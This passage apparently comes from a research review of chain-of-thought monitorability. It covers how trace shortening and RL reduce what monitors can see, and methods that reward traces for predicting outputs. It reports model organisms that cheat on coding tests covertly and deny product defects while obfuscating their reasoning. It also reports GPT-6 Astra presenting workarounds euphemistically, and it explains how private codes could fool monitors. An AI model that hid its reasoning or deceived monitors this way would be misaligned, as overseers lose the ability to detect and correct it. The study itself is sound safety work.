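Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then rated each trace from 0 to 4 for coverage (whether it contained the reasoning needed to reach the output) and for legibility. The monitorability score is the geometric mean of the two ratings. The table shows the average scores and the share of questions the model answered correctly.

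| Test | Monitorability before | After 100 steps | After 200 steps | Accuracy before | Accuracy after 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 3.794 | 3.617 | 3.480 | 50.4% | 44.3% |
| AIME (competition maths) | 3.869 | 3.734 | 3.628 | 77.9% | 58.8% |
| MMLU-Pro (mixed subjects) | 3.958 | 3.910 | 3.872 | 78.6% | 75.5% |

Monitorability fell on all three tests, including the two that used different kinds of questions from the training. A decline that looks small on average can include large losses on some traces. The drop of 0.314 on GPQA-Diamond could mean that every trace lost a little information, or that about one in twelve went from fully informative to useless. The second would matter much more to a developer looking for rare misbehaviour. The score also measures whether a reader could follow the model's reasoning to its answer, so it doesn't directly measure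 how many bad actions a monitor would miss.

*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* found some settings in which shorter traces were not less informative, and a trace can lose repetition or small talk without becoming harder to monitor. But *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer traces were generally easier to monitor, so a developer who shortens them should expect some loss of monitorability.

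### Lost information or better hiding?

GPT-OSS-120B lost reasoning it needed to solve problems as well as the reasoning a monitor looks for. A model that was getting better at hiding would have left out only what a monitor looks for. *Monitorability Is Trainable* describes the length penalty's effect on performance as slight, which is fair for MMLU-Pro but not for AIME, where accuracy fell by 19 percentage points. The penalty applied only to questions the model could answer reliably, but the tendency to write less seems to have carried over to problems that required longer reasoning.

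The model's compliance with instructions about its reasoning trace, a measure of its control over the trace, about doubled in the first 100 steps after adjusting for length. Over the next 100 steps, compliance went from 6.5% to 6.1%, a difference small enough to be chance, while monitorability on GPQA-Diamond fell by another 0.137. Growing control can't easily explain this later decline in monitorability, though it may have contributed to the earlier one.

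The researchers also looked for passages that influenced the model's answer. They cut each trace off at successive points, had the model continue, and checked whether adding the next passage changed the probability of the original answer by more than 10 percentage points. Before the length penalty, 41.9% of GPQA traces contained at least one such passage. Afterwards, 37.4% did, although the average trace had shrunk from 71 sentences to 24. The margins of error overlap, so the penalty may have removed mostly text that had little effect on the answer. That text can still be useful, because a remark such as "the user probably didn't want this" could alert a monitor to a problem even if it doesn't change what the agent does.

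Researchers could test for selective omission by deleting random sentences from the original traces until they were as short as the new ones. If a monitor did worse on the new traces than on the shortened ones, training would have removed information the monitor particularly needed. This result wouldn't prove that the model intended to hide anything, because incriminating remarks are often the ones a model needs least.

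A shortage of examples of hidden reasoning can't protect against this kind of loss, because a model doesn't need to know how to hide its reasoning to stop writing down things it doesn't need. Adding such examples could make the loss worse only if the model used them to decide what to omit.

According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, the model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol mostly because its traces were shorter, sometimes empty, and often left out or weakened the evidence a monitor needed. OpenAI attributes this to Astra having less need and less tendency to write out its reasoning. On three of the tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer traces of similar length from the two models.

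On two other tests, one about destructive actions and one about health questions, Astra remained harder to monitor even in longer traces. Adding a piece of information, such as a patient's opinion, changed Astra's answers, but the trace gave a reason that seemed unrelated to it. The trace therefore obscured what had influenced the answer, and its length doesn't explain why.

Output supervision isn't an obvious explanation either. In the health test that involved a patient's opinion, Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. If Astra had learned to leave such influences out of its answers and the habit had spread to its traces, we would expect its answers to acknowledge the opinion less often, too.

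Some of the differences were only in wording. In short traces on impossible coding tasks, Astra often presented a workaround as a normal way to organise code, while GPT-5.6 Sol more openly described it as bypassing a restriction. OpenAI doesn't think this was necessarily deliberate, and thinks most of the gap on those traces came from where the monitor's cutoff was set. Euphemisms like this are common in human text, so a model could learn them without reading any examples of covert reasoning.

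### Control can rise during reinforcement learning

OpenAI found in a November 2026 study that RL can also increase a model's control over its reasoning trace. It used this controllability and the ability to reason without a trace as stand-ins for monitorability. OpenAI cautions that both stand-ins are imperfect, but concludes that together they indicate models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

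The increase between recent models has been large. OpenAI compared how often three of them followed instructions about their traces, counting only traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens so that shorter ones wouldn't distort the result:

| Model | Traces that followed the instruction | Odds of following it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.7% | about 1 to 58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% | about 1 to 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% | about 3 to 2 |

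Astra did better on all eight kinds of instruction and all three sets of questions, so its gain didn't come from learning one or two formats. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra complied in 93% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 48%.

Measured in odds, the two increases are similar, roughly elevenfold and then eightfold, so growth may have been steadier than the apparent jump with Astra suggests. A developer who waited for compliance to become common before worrying about it would have had only one or two model releases to react.

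These figures don't show how much of the increase came from RL. The three models may also differ in their pretraining, architecture and use of text written by other models, which can raise control as well. Separating the causes would require testing the same model at several points in its RL training, with traces of similar length.

It is also unclear why RL would improve a model's control over its reasoning trace if no reward depends on that control. One possibility is that RL improves instruction-following in answers, and this carries over to the trace because the same network produces both, just as a habit of leaving out admissions can carry over. Another is that RL makes the model's reasoning more varied, so it relies less on fixed openings such as "Okay".

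OpenAI published examples of three models responding to a physics question and an instruction about capital letters. GPT-5.5 spent much of its trace discussing whether to obey the instruction, then broke it. GPT-5.6 Sol also debated the instruction and failed to follow it. Astra complied from the first word without mentioning the instruction. All three answered the question correctly. Earlier models would often have revealed an attempt to hide something by discussing it first, but Astra may not do so reliably.

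The important question for the scarcity hypothesis is whether this control extends to reasoning the model has to write down. In another of OpenAI's examples, Astra filled its trace with unrelated imagery and still answered a trivia question correctly, but recalling a fact takes little or no written reasoning. OpenAI saw no evidence that Astra could hide its reasoning on a task that required it to write out the steps. A lack of examples could be one reason, but the difficulty of doing two things in the same text may be enough to explain it.

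## Restoring informative reasoning after it has degraded

Training can make a model's reasoning traces less informative, but further training can restore some of the information a monitor needs. *Monitorability Is Trainable* trained three model organisms, each of which had lost monitorability in a different way, to write traces that better predict their own outputs. This training used no monitor and no labelled examples of bad behaviour. In the two models that had learned to misbehave covertly, a monitor then caught a much larger share of the remaining misbehaviour. But the models also behaved better, which accounts for much of the improvement.

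### Rewarding traces that predict the output

A developer looking for an unknown kind of misbehaviour can't label examples of it in advance. But if the misbehaviour shows up in the output, a trace that reveals more about the output may also reveal more about the misbehaviour. Anwar and colleagues therefore proposed rewarding a model for raising the conditional mutual information between its trace and its output:

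I(O;Z|X) = H(O|X) − H(O|X,Z)

X is the prompt, Z is the trace, O is the output and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term measures how uncertain a reader is about the output after seeing only the prompt, and the second measures how uncertain they remain after also seeing the trace.

To turn this into a reward, the model makes several attempts at the same prompt. A program then works out how likely each output would have been after each of the traces:

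reward = [ln(probability of the output after its own trace) − ln(average probability of that output after all the traces)] ÷ length of the output

Suppose there are two attempts and the output is a single token. If the output has a probability of 0.8 after its own trace and 0.2 after the other attempt's trace, the average is 0.5 and the reward is ln(0.8 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 0.47. If both probabilities are 0.5, the trace makes no difference and the reward is zero. The average includes the probability after the output's own trace, so the reward can't exceed ln 2 ≈ 0.69 with two attempts, or ln 16 ≈ 2.77 with 16.

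A model could raise its average reward by improving traces that are already clear. To prevent this, *Monitorability Is Trainable* gives the most informative quarter of traces for each prompt the same reward, so that training focuses on the rest. In every comparison, this produced higher monitorability than rewarding the plain average, both overall and for the worst traces.

A model might also increase its reward by copying its answer into the trace. This achieves little if every attempt gives the same answer, because the traces from other attempts then predict it just as well. Anwar and colleagues tested the risk by telling GPT-OSS-120B that it would be rewarded for reasoning that made its answer predictable. The share of traces with at least two copies of the answer rose from 3.8% to 55.1%. Only about 1% of traces showed an explicit attempt to exploit the reward, and the researchers concluded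 that current models don't seem to do so. However, average coverage fell from 3.81 to 3.52 out of 4, so some of the copying may have replaced useful explanation.

Anwar and colleagues show that a trace can help a monitor only if its mutual information with the output is above zero, but that this isn't enough. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, object that the reward can encourage information unrelated to what the monitor is looking for. For example, a trace that lists the variable names in a program makes the program more predictable without showing whether it cheats. The reward also can't distinguish between traces when the output never varies. If a support agent always answers "no" to a question, no trace can make that answer more predictable, so an honest trace gets no more reward than a misleading one.

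### Discouraging private codes

The reward depends on the model's own probabilities, so information that only the model can interpret can also raise it. Suppose a model announced a cheat before every honest solution and wrote ordinary reasoning before every cheat. Its traces would predict its outputs perfectly and earn a high reward, but a monitor that read them literally would always be wrong about whether the model had cheated.

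Anwar and colleagues saw signs of this problem when they rewarded a small model for both solving equations and making a monitor expect a wrong answer. They added the information reward in five runs. In one, the model stopped trying to fool the monitor, and in three it partly succeeded at both tasks. In the fifth, it developed reasoning that the monitor couldn't follow. That run had by far the highest information estimate, but the model did badly at the equations.

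*Monitorability Is Trainable* therefore adds a penalty for changing what a given trace leads to. It compares the model with a frozen copy of itself from before the repair, using a measure called χ² divergence. If a trace can lead to only two outputs, the measure is:

χ² = p₁² ÷ q₁ + p₂² ÷ q₂ − 1

Here p₁ and p₂ are the new probabilities of the two outputs after that trace, and q₁ and q₂ are the old ones. If a trace used to lead to a cheat 10% of the time and now does so 20% of the time, χ² is about 0.11. If it now leads to a cheat 90% of the time, χ² is about 7.1. The coding experiment had an average budget of 0.4, which left room for small changes but made it very hard to reverse a trace's meaning.

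The penalty doesn't restrict which traces the model writes, so the model can earn more reward by choosing traces that already lead to distinct outputs, without giving old traces new meanings. The penalty discourages new private codes, but it would protect any code the model had before the repair.

### Repairing the coding model

The first covert model was the small Qwen model that had learned to cheat on programming tests without alerting a monitor. During the repair, the researchers gave it no reward for passing tests or avoiding alarms. Its cheating rate fell from 86.3% to 26.6%, and the share of cheats the monitor caught rose from 1.4% to 37.4%. The table shows these results as counts per 1,000 programs, alongside the results of training without the penalty.

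| Per 1,000 programs | Before repair | After repair | After repair without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 112 | 486 | 207 |
| Cheats | 863 | 266 | 107 |
| Cheats the monitor missed | 852 | 170 | 49 |
| False alarms | 4 | 28 | 189 |

Without the penalty, the model cheated least, but more than two-thirds of its programs didn't work. The monitor also flagged 20.1% of the programs that weren't cheats, compared with 3.9% after the full repair. The usual monitorability score, g-mean², was still higher without the penalty, at about 0.44 against 0.36, but it doesn't account for whether the programs work.

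The repair needed no labels showing which programs cheated, but the researchers used such labels to choose the size of the penalty. They tried several budgets and picked 0.4 based on the monitor's recall and false-positive rate during training, which they couldn't have calculated without the labels. A budget of 0.5 gave a false-positive rate of 14.9%, although the results varied a lot between runs. A developer without labels might struggle to find a good setting.

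### Repairing the customer-support model

The second covert model was the version of GPT-OSS-120B that had learned from synthetic documents to deny product defects and obfuscate its reasoning. After 700 steps of repair, it denied a real defect in 24.5% of runs, down from 55.6%, and disclosed it in 74.6%, up from 17.3%. The monitor caught 93.1% of the remaining denials, compared with 39.5% of denials before repair, and its false-positive rate fell from 9.4% to 0.8%.

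Recall rose from 38.6% to 92.6% even when the researchers counted only scenarios in which the model made at least one false denial both before and after the repair. They used this restriction to check whether recall had risen only because the model stopped lying in the scenarios where its lies were hardest to catch.

The model's honesty was less stable than the monitor's recall:

| Repair steps | False denials | Recall on false denials |
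|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.6% | 39.5% |
| 300 | 35.3% | 64.0% |
| 500 | 14.1% | 85.0% |
| 700 | 24.5% | 93.1% |

The rise in denials after step 500 may be chance, since the standard error at step 700 was 11.2 points. But the reward doesn't particularly favor honesty, because a trace that openly states a plan to lie can predict the output as well as one that states a plan to tell the truth.

Without the penalty, the model disclosed every defect, so there were no denials left and the researchers couldn't measure whether a monitor would have caught them. The penalty may have preserved some of the deception, because it kept the model close to the behavior its traces had led to when it was deceptive.

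### Partial recovery after shortening

The third model, another version of GPT-OSS-120B, had lost useful reasoning after 200 steps of training with a length penalty. With the looser of two budgets, the repair restored 56.3% of the lost monitorability on GPQA-Diamond, 42.4% on MMLU-Pro and 23.6% on AIME. It kept 72% to 82% of the reduction in trace length. The paper's abstract says that the method recovers "most or all" of the lost monitorability across the three models, which overstates the result for this one.

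The repaired traces were also longer, which might explain the gain. One way to check is to compare them with the same model's traces after only 100 steps of shortening, which were about as long.

| Test | After 200 steps and repair | After 100 steps, no repair |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 3.657 (384 tokens) | 3.617 (367 tokens) |
| MMLU-Pro | 3.908 (119 tokens) | 3.910 (115 tokens) |
| AIME | 3.685 (1,637 tokens) | 3.734 (1,583 tokens) |

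The scores, out of 4, are very similar, so for this model the repair achieved about as much as stopping the shortening halfway would have. The repair could still be useful to a developer who has only the shortened model. Accuracy on AIME also recovered a little, from 58.8% to 64.2%, but remained well below the original 77.9%.

The repair didn't noticeably increase the model's control over its traces. After adjusting for length, compliance with instructions about the trace went from 6.1% to 6.0% with the tighter budget and to 7.0% with the looser one.

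### Revealing bad behaviour or replacing it

*Monitorability Is Trainable* distinguishes two ways monitorability can improve. In revelation, the model continues to cheat, but its trace now shows the cheating. In replacement, the model reasons differently and stops cheating. The reward favours neither, so the outcome depends on which kind of trace the model can more easily produce. A model that was penalised for writing openly about cheating may find it easier to return to honest work than to write about cheating again.

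The repair mostly replaced the coding model's behaviour. When the researchers gave the repaired traces to the unrepaired model and had it write the code, it solved 47.6% of the problems, compared with 12.0% after its own traces. The repaired model solved 48.2% after the same repaired traces. The unrepaired model could therefore already write correct code, but it rarely wrote the reasoning that led to it.

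The drop in missed cheats also came mostly from replacement. If recall had stayed at 1.4%, the lower cheating rate would have reduced missed cheats per 1,000 programs from 852 to about 262. Better detection accounts for the further drop to 170.

Better detection played a larger part in the customer-support model. False denials that the monitor missed fell from about 34% to about 2% of runs with a defect. Fewer denials alone would have lowered the figure to about 15%, and better detection accounted for the remaining drop. However, the repaired model discloses the defect in all ten published examples, so none shows its more detectable lies.

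There is also some evidence that reasoning became more revealing in a model that nobody had trained to obfuscate. On SORRY-Bench, the better of two monitors became more accurate at predicting from part of a reasoning trace whether the response would be safe, with balanced accuracy rising from 64.5% to 69.8%. The share of unsafe responses to harmful requests barely changed, going from 21.9% to 22.8%.

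Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, came closer to pure revelation with a different method. They trained three models with faulty rewards for exceeding a word limit, preferring answers by Google's Gemini models, or writing code that failed some tests. The models learned these behaviours while their traces mostly discussed the task as stated. Another model then described what the reward seemed to favour, based on a sample of outputs and their rewards. Yan and Hewitt restarted the training from the original models, put this description in half of the prompts, and taught the models to write the resulting traces even when the prompt didn't include the description.

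The monitor's average recall rose from 18% to 85%, while the cheating rate fell only from 87% to 79%. Most of that fall came from one model on one task. Some of the new traces were very direct. In one, the model wrote that it needed to produce buggy code. But false alarms also increased for models trained on the correct reward, especially on the answer-comparison task.

This method could be valuable even without the retraining, because a developer who reads that the reward favours answers by Gemini can correct the reward.

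### Using labels and monitors

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) points out that most earlier methods for making reasoning traces more informative need a second model during training, such as a judge or a monitor. Fu and colleagues tested three methods on pairs of prompts that differed only in an added influence, such as a suggested answer or an incentive to deceive. In two, the model learned from a copy of itself that had extra guidance on explaining the influence. The third used RL with a monitor.

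Monitorability rose in all 27 combinations of model, method and monitor, and in 26 of them on a stricter score. The stricter score is useful because the usual correction for answers that a hint didn't cause gives only a best case. If a hint causes two-thirds of the hinted answers and a monitor flags 48% of all hinted answers, the corrected recall is 72%, but only if the hint caused every flagged answer. In the worst case, the monitor also flags every answer the model would have given anyway, and so catches only (0.48 + 0.667 − 1) ÷ 0.667 ≈ 22% of the answers that the hint caused.

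Worryingly, when the prompt contains an incentive to deceive, the RL method rewards the model most for deceiving openly. The model gets 4 points if it does what the influence encourages and says so in its trace, but none if it does neither. The information reward avoids this particular problem because it doesn't depend on whether the model gave in to the influence.

### When the pressure returns

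*Monitorability Is Trainable* reports repairing only model organisms, and only after the training that degraded them had ended. The researchers didn't test whether the repaired models would stay monitorable if a developer resumed training against a monitor. They list this as future work, along with testing failures that arise naturally in stronger agents.

The closest evidence comes from Anwar and colleagues, who used the information reward to prevent obfuscation rather than reverse it, while also rewarding the model for avoiding alarms. On the programming and maths tasks, the monitor ended up about as accurate as when they rewarded correct verdicts directly, which requires labels. On the Lean task, the model still cheated, but less.

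The information reward did worse when fooling the monitor was the explicit goal. In the equations experiment, the monitor still wrongly rejected 80% of the traces from a larger model with this reward. When the researchers told the monitor to allow for missing steps, adding the reward almost fully restored the monitor's accuracy. A developer might therefore need to keep the reward as long as the pressure lasts and also improve the monitor.

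It is also unclear how much such a repair would help with the strongest models. The forum post *astra is hard to monitor* predicts that monitoring traces will probably never be easier than it is now. Successfully repairing a model like GPT-6 Astra would count against that prediction, but Astra writes less partly because it doesn't need to write as much. Such a model could earn the information reward by stating its decision in the trace without its reasons. That would help a monitor stop a bad action, but not find out why the model chose it.
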